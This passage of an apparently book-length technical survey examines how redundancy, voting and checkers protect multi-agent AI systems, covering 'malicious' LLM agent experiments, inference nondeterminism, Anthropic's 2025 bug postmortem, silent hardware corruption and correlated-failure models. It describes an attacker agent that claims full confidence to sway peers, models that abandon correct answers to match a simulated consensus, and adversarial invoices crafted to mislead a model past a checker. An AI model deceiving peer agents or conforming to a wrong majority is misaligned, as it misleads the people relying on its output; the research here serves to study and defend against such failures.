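In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report much better results on questions that have right answers. They connected seven agents in six network shapes: a chain, a tree, a star, a random network, a layered network and a complete network, in which every agent hears every other. The agents answered ten grade-school word problems from GSM8K and ten questions from XSTest, which checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game.

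The researchers measured the share of agents that were right before and after they exchanged messages, and the share of questions on which the group's answer was right. All three measure correctness, and a group can score well on the last one while its members still disagree.

When six of the seven agents (85.7%) were malicious, the groups got 70% to 90% of the mathematics problems right, and 10% to 90% of XSTest, depending on the network. The paper presents this as exceeding the classical bound, which requires that fewer than one third of the members be faulty.

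However, the "malicious" agents were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo with the same helpful instructions as the one honest agent, a copy of the stronger GPT-4o-mini, so they were not trying to mislead anyone. Before any messages were exchanged, 63% to 71% of the agents' answers to the mathematics problems were already right. Even if the honest agent made no mistakes, the other six must have been right more than half the time. On average, four or five of the seven started with the correct answer, so a majority vote would probably have done well. The experiment does not show that a group can reach the right answer when six of its seven members are wrong, let alone dishonest.

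Zheng and colleagues also designed a method that gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then takes the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, the agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier called a probe estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. The probe version used two Llama models and partly different questions. The table gives the results for the complete network, again with six "malicious" agents out of seven.

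| Task and method | Agents right at the start | Agents right at the end | Group's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no confidence scores | 63% | 81% | 90% |
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Mathematics, probe | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| XSTest, no confidence scores | 27% | 74% | 80% |
| XSTest, stated confidence | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| XSTest, probe | 14% | 100% | 100% |

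In the probe tests, the group answered every question correctly even though only one agent in seven was right at the start. But the researchers had trained the probe on answers already marked right or wrong, and an agent cannot fool it by claiming to be confident, so it works as a trusted checker, which the classical problem does not provide. The agents also did not always agree. In a star network with a weaker model at the centre, only two of the seven ended with the right answer, but the group still scored 100% because the final rule chose the answer with the highest confidence.

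### When an agent can check the answer

The results seem to conflict largely because the tasks differ. In the number game, 17 is as good as 32, so an agent can rely only on what the others propose, as in the classical problem. In mathematics, an agent can rework the problem and reject a wrong answer even if all six other agents give it. The bound does not rule this out, because the agent's evidence comes from the mathematics rather than from the other agents.

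The experiments support this reading only in part. The number games show how hard agreement can be when there is nothing to check, but the bound cannot explain those failures, because groups failed with far fewer faulty agents than it allows and even with none. On the mathematics problems, accuracy in the complete network rose from 63% to 81%, but agents could have achieved that by copying a majority that was often right. The XSTest result is better evidence because accuracy rose from 27% to 74% even though most agents started out wrong on more than half of the questions. But this result rests on ten questions, and the gain almost disappeared when the same models stated their confidence. None of the experiments tested the reading directly by giving the same agents one task that they can check and one that they cannot.

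Lee and colleagues relied more directly on checking. Their agents score their neighbours' answers, and each agent solves the problem again before scoring an answer. It then discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, if they score below its own, and reconsiders its own answer in light of the rest. The group repeats this six times.

In their main mathematics test, with two weaker models and one attacker among the seven agents, the majority answer was right 79% to 80% of the time. The stated-confidence method of Zheng and colleagues was right only 35% to 43% of the time in the same test. The attacker claimed full confidence in its wrong answers, and the accuracy of the stronger agents fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%. This one dishonest agent did far more damage than the six weaker but honest agents did in the earlier mathematics test.

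Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model from 2026, on problems from a mathematics competition. With four honest agents and three attackers, their method got 93.3% of the problems right and the confidence method 10%. But the honest agents had solved every problem before exchanging any messages, so the discussion slightly lowered their accuracy. In the earlier test, too, the group did about as well as one of its stronger members working alone, and it needed 91 model calls per question. With smaller open models, the group got between 72% and 74% right, compared with 68% for a stronger agent alone. If a user knows which agent is reliable, asking that agent alone takes far fewer model calls, so the method is more useful when nobody knows which agents to trust.

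An agent that can check an answer may also fail to act on the result. *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One*, by alphasignalai, describes a University of Waterloo experiment in which prompts told a model that other agents had agreed on a contrary answer. As the title indicates, a model could work out the right answer and still go along with the wrong one. The agreement was simulated, and no other agents sent live messages.

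### Faults that nobody scripted

The researchers chose how many agents would misbehave, and in most of these experiments they also chose how, so the results don't measure how often agents go wrong on their own or how many do so at once. A scripted attack may also be easier to recognize than a genuine mistake. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the attackers replayed answers to different questions, so an agent that checked would probably find a number unrelated to the problem. By contrast, a model that misreads an invoice is more likely to report a plausible total.

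The script can also determine which kind of failure appears. An agent instructed to prevent agreement will tend to cause timeouts. An agent that wrongly believes the total is 1,420 euros will try to persuade the others, so the group may agree on the wrong value. The number-game runs without attackers also had unscripted failures, including many timeouts. But every number an honest agent started with was acceptable, so those runs provide little evidence of how often agents would persuade one another of a false answer.

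The weaker models used by Zheng and Lee and their colleagues made genuine mistakes, but the stronger models in the same groups could often correct them. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent follows the protocol, replies on time and sends everyone the same message, but endorses a wrong result because its reasoning is faulty. If the stronger agents have all learned the same wrong rule for reading an invoice, an agent that recalculates the total to check its neighbour's answer will get the same wrong total of 1,420 euros and give that answer a high score.

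## Why do identical copies of a model sometimes behave differently?

Three copies of one language model often return different text, even though they have the same weights and are all working properly. This is a problem for redundancy, because a voter can only compare outputs, and a difference between these outputs is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

### State machine replication

State machine replication is Schneider's method of running deterministic copies. A state machine is a program whose behaviour depends only on its stored data (its state) and the request it is handling. For state s and request x, one function gives the output, λ(s, x), and another gives the next state, δ(s, x). Because both functions are fixed, working copies stay identical as long as they handle the same requests in the same order.

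Identical copies can behave differently if they process the same requests in different orders. Suppose three copies of a payments ledger each hold a balance of 1,500 euros and receive two requests, one to pay 1,240 euros and one to pay 500. Each copy pays whichever request it processes first and declines the other because too little money is left. Copies that process the requests in different orders therefore end up with different balances, although none is faulty. To prevent this, the copies first agree on a numbering of the requests, for example with Paxos. They can then find a faulty copy while exchanging little data, by comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from the whole state.

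This reasoning fails if the output depends on anything besides s and x. A program that reads the clock or draws a random number has a hidden input, and two healthy copies may receive different values of it. Engineers can remove the hidden input or make it part of the request, for instance by drawing the random number once and sending it to every copy. A language model's hidden inputs include the random numbers it uses to choose words and the requests of other users.

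### Sampling and rounding

A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before picking one. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, but the output often still varies because the scores can change slightly from one run to the next.

Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a model that has written "1," must choose between "240" and "420" as the next token. Each token's score is the sum of three numbers.

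| Next token | Sum | Exact result | Adding from left to right | Adding the last two first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 12.4 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 12.48 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| 420 | 12.5 − 0.04 − 0.04 | 12.42 | 12.5 | 12.4 |

If the computer adds the numbers from left to right, 12.4 + 0.04 is 12.44, which rounds to 12.4, and adding the second 0.04 gives 12.4 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, they make 0.08, and 12.4 + 0.08 is 12.48, which rounds to 12.5. The other score changes in the opposite direction, so the model writes 1,420 with one order and 1,240 with the other.

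Real computers keep more digits than in this example, and two scores are seldom so close, but a model performs an enormous number of additions for every token. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines published a study of the effect, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It includes a program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

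The order of the additions changes because of batching. A server processes many users' requests together in batches to make full use of its chip. When a batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute a whole sum alone. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. This is faster, but it changes where rounding happens. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so their requests can affect how the model reads an invoice.

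On the same GPU (the type of chip that runs most models), the result for one request changes only when the software processes it in a batch of a different size. Repeating the same multiplication gives identical results every time. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines argues that this is mostly wrong, because the operations that produce a model's answer do not depend on which core finishes first.

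Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

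No version made up more than 7.8% of the answers, so two answers picked at random would be identical at most 7.8% of the time. A voter that required two identical texts out of three would return nothing at least three times in four, even though no copy had failed. This result comes from one prompt and one model, and a 1,000-token answer has many more places to diverge than an invoice total.

Thinking Machines then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new code, which the company had done little to optimize, was slower. With a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Determinism can slow training much less, probably because training batches usually have a fixed size. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that deterministic training at ByteDance changed the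 time per step by no more than 0.01%.

If all copies add in the same fixed order and use the same random number, the argument from state machine replication holds again, and a difference between copies does indicate a fault. But determinism does not make the answers more accurate. In the example above, a computer that always adds from left to right will report 1,420 every time.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

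Copies can also differ because only some of the servers have a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in detail three bugs that lowered the quality of some answers from Claude, its family of language models, in August and early September 2025. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for answers of the same quality from all three.

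The routing bug began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to the model Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing to accept up to a million tokens of text at once. At first this happened to about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to the load balancer caused more misrouting, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, a programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. On other companies' clouds, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic does not link this bug to any one kind of chip.

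On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers that handle requests sent directly to the company. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely fits the context. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

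A workaround for another problem had hidden the compiler bug. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished on TPUs when the temperature was zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. The engineers added a workaround, then corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround in late August 2025. This exposed the bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes made a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and some Sonnet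 4 requests. It switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

The routing bug is the only one for which Anthropic gives the share of requests affected, so outsiders can't compare the sizes of the three bugs. The table classifies them by kind instead, using three of the viewpoints from Avižienis and colleagues. "Inconsistent" here means that some users received correct service while others did not, although most of them were asking different questions.

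| Bug | Domain | Detectability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Content: poorer answers | Unsignalled | Inconsistent between users, but often persistent for one user |
| TPU configuration | Content: tokens that do not fit | Unsignalled, though a simple check for foreign characters finds some cases | Inconsistent |
| Compiler | Content: wrong choice of tokens | Unsignalled | Inconsistent, even when one user repeats a prompt |

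Because the servers gave no warning, Anthropic had to learn of the bugs from its own tests or from complaints. The tests did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but at first the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the increase with the load-balancer change. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that the company had identified the root causes in an entry dated 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared.

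Comparing the text of two copies' answers would have done little to reveal the misrouting. If Claude's answers varied as much as the answers about Feynman did, at least 92 of every 100 pairs would have differed even without misrouting. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, fewer than two of every 100 pairs would have included a misrouted request.

Copies can also differ temporarily while a repair is being installed. Anthropic released its routing fix on 4 September and finished installing it on Amazon Bedrock by 18 September. During those two weeks, some requests went through the corrected software and others through the old version. Whenever an operator updates servers in stages, two copies may differ only because one of them has the update.

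### Chips that compute wrong values

A chip can miscalculate without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) studied it in Google's data centres in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. They write that designers of large systems can no longer assume, as they often do, that a hardware error will stop the program at once. They estimate that about one chip in 1,000 silently corrupts data, with a range of 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine. They treat these figures as lower bounds because their tests cannot find every bad chip. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per 1,000 devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of bits that flip at random.

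A defective chip gives correct results most of the time. Among AI chips that Mitra and colleagues already knew to be defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked computation, or about one every 45 days.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training. At that rate, a group of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. These figures come from training and test programs, and chips that serve users may run different calculations. Meta warns that a corrupted result can reach thousands of users when a chip is serving a model.

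The faults can be hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues repeated one multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct result was a very large negative number, but the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large positive number or infinity. Zheng, Wang and colleagues describe engineers who restarted a training run ten times from the same saved point. The first two runs went wrong, the next two did not, and later runs went wrong at different steps. Some defective GPUs failed on every repeat of the calculation that had exposed them, while others failed on as few as one in 100 million repeats.

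A short test can easily miss faults like these. Zheng, Wang and colleagues found that artificial stress tests caught fewer than 40% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues put the figure at about 70%. Both teams worked with ByteDance, so the gap probably reflects different tests or different samples of chips.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, including some that cause errors only after some use. Zheng, Wang and colleagues blame gradual wear, because only a quarter of their cases appeared in tests before deployment and 40% appeared after about a year. Either way, chips that pass their first tests need to be tested again later.

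One defect can produce several of Cristian's classes of failure. In a case from Zheng, Wang and colleagues, a wrong value made two sets of data differ in size, and the program crashed. But most of the incidents found by Lei and colleagues set off no alarm in the training software, which checks for results that are infinite or not valid numbers. Engineers also can't assume that only one bit will be wrong, because single-bit changes were a minority of the bit-flip errors in the GPU simulations reported in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

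Comparing copies works well for detecting these faults if the software is deterministic. Zheng, Wang and colleagues built a system that divides a training cluster into two replicas, gives both the same data and compares checksums of their results. This adds 3% to the running time while the test lasts. They explain that without determinism, engineers cannot distinguish a hardware error from random variation.

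Google's Gemini Team used a similar check when it trained the models described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The software repeated any training step whose measurements looked suspicious and compared checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and only 6% of the repeats revealed a genuine hardware error, which is about one step in 6,700. The other 94% were false alarms, but the engineers could tolerate them because an exact repeat was quick and showed whether the hardware was at fault.

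### When copies agree and when they differ

For a voter, the cause of a difference matters less than whether any of the outputs is wrong. The table separates three cases.

| Outputs of the copies | Example | Result of comparing them |
|---|---|---|
| Different, and both acceptable | One answer gives Feynman's birthplace as Queens, the other as New York City | False alarm |
| Different, and one wrong | A copy on a defective chip reports 1,420 euros, and another reports 1,240 | The comparison detects the error |
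| The same, and wrong | Every copy misreads the same invoice layout and reports 1,420 euros | The comparison misses the error |

When two copies give different outputs and one is wrong, the copy that produced it may not be faulty. A model that gives the right total in 95% of its samples will sometimes give a wrong one, and restarting the server or replacing the chip would not make wrong totals less frequent.

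These cases test the common advice to deploy identical AI components and accept their consensus. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) includes this advice among practices collected from 205 academic and 69 other sources, found in searches up to July 2022.

The advice is sound for defective chips. If defects are independent, two randomly chosen chips will both be defective about one time in a million, and they would also have to make the same error on the same request. But the advice works only if each copy runs on its own chip and the copies' requests take separate routes. With routing like Anthropic's, several requests from one user could go to the same misconfigured server.

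For written answers, the advice leads to many false alarms, because two good summaries rarely have the same wording. Designers can avoid most false alarms by comparing only the part of the answer that matters, such as the total in euros. Summaries have no such part, so comparing them requires a learned component, like those in Patel and colleagues' voter, and that component can also make mistakes.

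Consensus among identical copies is weakest against errors the model has learned, which probably cause most wrong totals. Suppose a chip reads 1,000 invoices an hour and the model misreads one in 100. By Google's figures, a hardware defect makes a randomly chosen chip produce a wrong output about once in 1.1 million hours. In that time the model would misread about 11 million invoices. Consensus doesn't catch misreadings caused by a solid fault in the weights, because every copy has the same weights.

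Running the copies deterministically makes a defective chip easy to find, but it also removes the random variation that lets some copies avoid another copy's mistake. An operator can get both benefits by occasionally repeating runs deterministically to test the chips and leaving random sampling on when the copies vote.

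## How much does correlation reduce the benefit of redundancy?

Suppose three models each misread one invoice in ten, and a voter takes the majority. If the models fail independently, one model's error doesn't change the chance that another errs. Exactly two are then wrong on 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of invoices, and all three on 0.1%. Most of the models are therefore wrong on 2.8% of invoices, compared with 10% for a single model. With five models the figure is 0.86%, and adding more can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

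If the models always fail on the same invoices, the failure rate stays at 10% however many models there are. Most real groups fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent failure. The calculations that come before the discussion of voting below count the vote as a failure whenever most of the models are wrong, even if their wrong totals differ.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

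Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why we should not expect programs written by separate teams to fail independently. They imagined all the programs that different teams might write to one specification. The difficulty of an input x, θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on x, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, is the failure rate p of a typical program.

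If two teams work separately, their versions both fail on a given input x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of these squares:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ)

The variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It is zero if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and two versions fail together with probability greater than p². Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time in one set of conditions and 60% in another. If each set of conditions occurs half the time, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails in 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the same conditions affect both coins.

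The effect can be much larger. Suppose 90% of invoices are ordinary and have a difficulty of 0.02, while 10% have an unusual layout and a difficulty of 0.82. The average is still 0.10, but two versions both fail on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8% of invoices, instead of the 1% that independence would give. If one version has failed, the invoice has an 82% chance of being unusual, and the second version's chance of failing rises from 10% to 68%.

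On an input of difficulty θ, at least two of three versions fail with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This is 0.1% for the ordinary invoices, 91% for the unusual ones, and 9.3% overall. The table compares this case with two others that have the same average difficulty.

| Number of versions | All invoices at 0.10 | 10% of invoices at 0.82, the rest at 0.02 | 20% of invoices at 0.42, the rest at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
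| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Ever more | tends to 0 | tends to 10% | tends to 0 |

In the middle case, three versions fail slightly less often than one, but each additional pair raises the failure rate. As the number of versions grows, the share that fail on an input approaches that input's difficulty. A large enough group therefore gets every input with a difficulty below 0.5 right and every input above 0.5 wrong, so its failure rate approaches the share of inputs with a difficulty above 0.5, which here is the 10% with unusual layouts. In the last column, no input has a difficulty above 0.5, so adding versions helps, but slowly.

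Majority voting can fail more often than a single version. If every failure occurs on inputs with a difficulty of 0.6, a single version fails on 60% of those inputs and a majority of three fails on 65%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that, on average, voting is no worse than a single version if no input has a difficulty above 0.5.

Eckhardt and Lee also showed that failures can be far from independent even when every input is fairly easy. In one of their examples, no input has a difficulty above 0.10, and a typical version fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in the model it takes 17. They had no data on real difficulties and chose these values for illustration, so the example doesn't show how misleading the independence assumption usually is.

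The formulas also describe an average over all the versions that teams might write. Two particular versions may fail on entirely different inputs or on exactly the same ones.

### Copies of one model

For copies of one deterministic program, θ is always 0 or 1, because either every copy fails on an input or none does. Since θ² then equals θ, two copies fail together exactly as often as a single copy does.

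Copies of an ordinary program are less likely to fail together when their internal states or inputs differ. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pair survived 82% of software failures, because many of them depended on an internal state that the second machine did not share. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers slightly altered an input that had made a program fail, then ran the program again. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

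Copies of a language model can also give different answers to the same input if the model samples its words at random. Here the difficulty θ(x) is the chance that one sample is wrong on input x. Samples drawn separately from the same weights are independent once the input is fixed, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies, with the model's possible answers in place of the possible programs. Taking a majority vote over many samples therefore reduces errors on invoices where θ(x) is below 0.5 and increases them where it is above 0.5.

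### Different methods, different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee draw all versions from one population, so an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and its own average failure rate, pA or pB. The chance that one version of each kind fails is

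P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for the other, and both methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If both methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals the variance of that function and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's.

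Suppose method A reads a picture of the invoice and has a difficulty of 0.82 on the 10% of invoices with faint print. Method B reads the text in an electronic file and has a difficulty of 0.82 on a different 10% with unusual layouts. Both have a difficulty of 0.02 on everything else, so each is wrong 10% of the time. They both fail on 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.82 × 0.02 = 0.36% of invoices, about a third of the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

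This advantage disappears if a tenth of the invoices that are hard for A are also hard for B, which puts the pair back at 1%. If half are, both fail on 3.6% of invoices. Designers therefore need to know which inputs each method fails on, as well as how often it fails.

Making one version more reliable can make the pair less reliable. Popov and Strigini point out that a better version may have more failures in common with its partner than the old one did. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

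Negative covariance is possible in theory, but designers cannot count on it. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, notes that in experiments such as Knight and Leveson's, groups of separately written programs were much less reliable than they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

### The beta factor

Engineers who assess pumps or reactor controls seldom know how difficult every situation is, so many use a simpler model with a single number, the beta factor (β). β is the probability that, when one of several parallel components (a channel) fails, a common cause has also made the others fail. A common cause is one event or defect that affects several components, such as a flood that reaches every pump.

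If each of two channels fails on one demand in 1,000 and β is 0.1, then both fail from a common cause on one demand in 10,000. Independent failures coincide on less than one demand in a million. Fully independent channels would both fail on one demand in a million, so this pair fails about 100 times as often. A third channel would remove most of the coinciding independent failures but none of the common-cause failures.

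Littlewood repeats an example from a 1981 hardware study. Two of three channels must work, and the system may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the channels failed independently, each could fail on up to 1.8% of demands and the system would still meet that target. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit falls to 0.5%. The study had some data for beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4.

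The model assumes that common causes account for a fixed share of failures, so halving a channel's failure rate also halves the rate of common failures. Littlewood doubts this but says there is little hard evidence either way. In the worst case, better engineering removes only the failures that affect a single channel. If each channel in the example above improved from one failure in 1,000 to one in 5,000 while the common failures stayed at one in 10,000, β would rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

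The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause makes every channel fail. In the invoice example with unusual layouts, two versions both fail on 6.8% of invoices, and a beta factor of 0.66 reproduces this rate. For majority voting among three versions, the same beta factor predicts a failure rate of 7.0%, which falls towards 6.6% as more versions are added. The true rate is 9.3% with three versions and rises towards 10% with more. The model underestimates the failures because it cannot represent an invoice that most versions misread but some read correctly. Eckhardt and Lee make a similar objection to any model that describes dependence with one correlation coefficient.

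### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way?

Two versions can fail on the same invoice and report different totals. Eckhardt and Lee count this as a system failure, just as they do when the totals match. They were concerned with critical functions such as flight control, and assumed that nothing else could take over if the versions disagreed. In many other systems, it matters whether the wrong totals match, because a disagreement can serve as a warning. If three versions report 1,240, 1,420 and 1,204 euros, for example, the voter finds no majority and can send the invoice to a person. Matching wrong totals give no such warning. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several components fail with errors so similar that comparing their outputs does not reveal them.

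How often this happens depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. With the unusual layouts above, exactly two of the three versions are wrong on 3.74% of invoices and all three on 5.51%, so at least two are wrong on 9.25%. The table splits this 9.25% by what the voter does, assuming each failing version outputs one of the possible wrong totals at random.

| Possible wrong totals | Voter returns a wrong total | Voter finds no majority |
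|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.25% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.92% | 7.33% |
| 100 | 0.20% | 9.05% |

The first row describes a question with only two possible answers, such as whether an invoice is overdue, so versions that are wrong together must give the same wrong answer. The other rows are optimistic for invoice totals, because versions rarely choose a wrong total at random. If the page prints a subtotal in large type where most suppliers print the total, most of the failing versions may report the subtotal. The result is then close to the first row, even though a thousand other wrong totals were possible.

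The distribution of errors also changes the effect of adding versions. When 82% of versions are wrong, a voter that requires a majority cannot return the right total, but a voter that returns the most common total can if the errors are scattered. With 100 versions, about 18 would report the right total of 1,240 euros, while the other 82 might report dozens of different totals. As the number of versions grows, the second voter converges on the most probable answer for that input, which is the right total if each wrong total comes from less than 18% of versions.

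To predict the result of a vote, designers need to measure how often components fail on the same input and how often they then give the same wrong answer. The rate of shared failures limits how often a majority vote can be correct, and the rate of matching wrong answers determines how many of the remaining cases reach the user without a warning.

### A checker beside the model

Popov and Strigini show that the covariance also appears when the model is paired with a checker, such as a short program that tests each total before payment. A checker does a different job from the model and might be expected to make different mistakes, but its coverage, the share of the model's failures that it catches, can vary from input to input and may be lowest where the model fails most.

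Suppose the model gets the total wrong on 2% of ordinary invoices and 82% of the 10% with unusual layouts, for an overall error rate of 10%. A checker catches 95% of the errors on ordinary invoices and 50% on unusual ones, so its coverage averaged over all invoices is 90.5%. Multiplying the 10% error rate by the checker's average miss rate of 9.5% suggests that wrong totals would get through on about 0.95% of invoices. The actual figure is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.5 = 4.2%, because most of the model's errors occur where the checker is weak.

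Coverage therefore depends on both the model and the checker. If the company replaces the model, the old measurement no longer applies, because the new model may make kinds of mistakes that the checker misses.

### When one channel might be perfect

Engineers can still multiply two probabilities in one arrangement. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) describes a system with a complex channel A and a very simple channel B, either of which can put the system into a safe state. The work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The second is hard-wired and far simpler.

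Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. For B, Littlewood and Rushby do not use a failure rate. They use pB, the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system can fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect. If pA and pB are known, then

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

The multiplication is valid because, given pA and pB, the events "A fails on this demand" and "B is imperfect" are independent. B either contains a fault or doesn't, regardless of the demand, so learning that this demand is hard does not change the probability that B has one. Two failure rates cannot be multiplied, because if A fails, the demand is probably hard, which makes B more likely to fail on it too. The calculation pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

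In practice, engineers have to estimate pA and pB, and one mistake can affect both. If the designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, both channels may do the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability, C, for such shared faults, which makes the limit approximately C + pA × pB. They consider 1 in 100,000 plausible for C and 1 in 1,000 plausible for each of pA and pB, which gives a limit of 1.1 in 100,000. Shared faults account for about nine tenths of it. Reducing pA and pB to 1 in 10,000 each would lower the limit only to about 1 in 100,000.

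Littlewood and Rushby wrote about conventional software, but their argument doesn't depend on how A works, so A could be a learned component. The checker, however, must be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be credible, which rules out a second language model. Its developers also need an exact statement of what it should detect. A short program can't recognize every wrong invoice total, but it can enforce the rule that no payment exceeds the amount on an approved purchase order. The limit then applies only to payments that break this rule. If the order is for 1,300 euros and the model reports 1,290 instead of 1,240, even a perfect checker will let the payment through.

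The checker also needs its own source of information. A monitor that adds up the line items does not have one if the model extracts those items, because the model may omit the same items from both the list and the total. The purchase order is a better reference if it comes from the company's own records and the model cannot change it. When a checker and the main channel share a sensor or a data source, Littlewood and Rushby count failures of the shared part separately, as they do with C.

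The rule must also be right, and blocking the model's output must be safe. In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but the roll was real. A false alarm about an invoice only delays a payment, but a checker that stops a car whenever it disagrees with the detector could cause an accident.

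If a payment system meets these conditions, the gain is large. Suppose the model proposes a payment above the approved amount on one invoice in 100, the checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and C is 1 in 100,000. The limit is then 2 overpayments in 100,000 invoices, averaged over all the checkers that the same development process might produce. But a company uses only one of these checkers, which either never lets an overpayment through or has a fault that may let them through repeatedly.

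An attacker can raise pA from the value measured in tests to 1 by sending only invoices that mislead the model. The limit is then C + pB, or about 1 in 1,000, and the company's protection depends entirely on the checker and the records it uses.

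## How often do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Separately built versions help less the more often they fail on the same inputs, and researchers have to measure how often that happens. The best-known measurement is in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), which reported on 27 programs that students had written to one specification.

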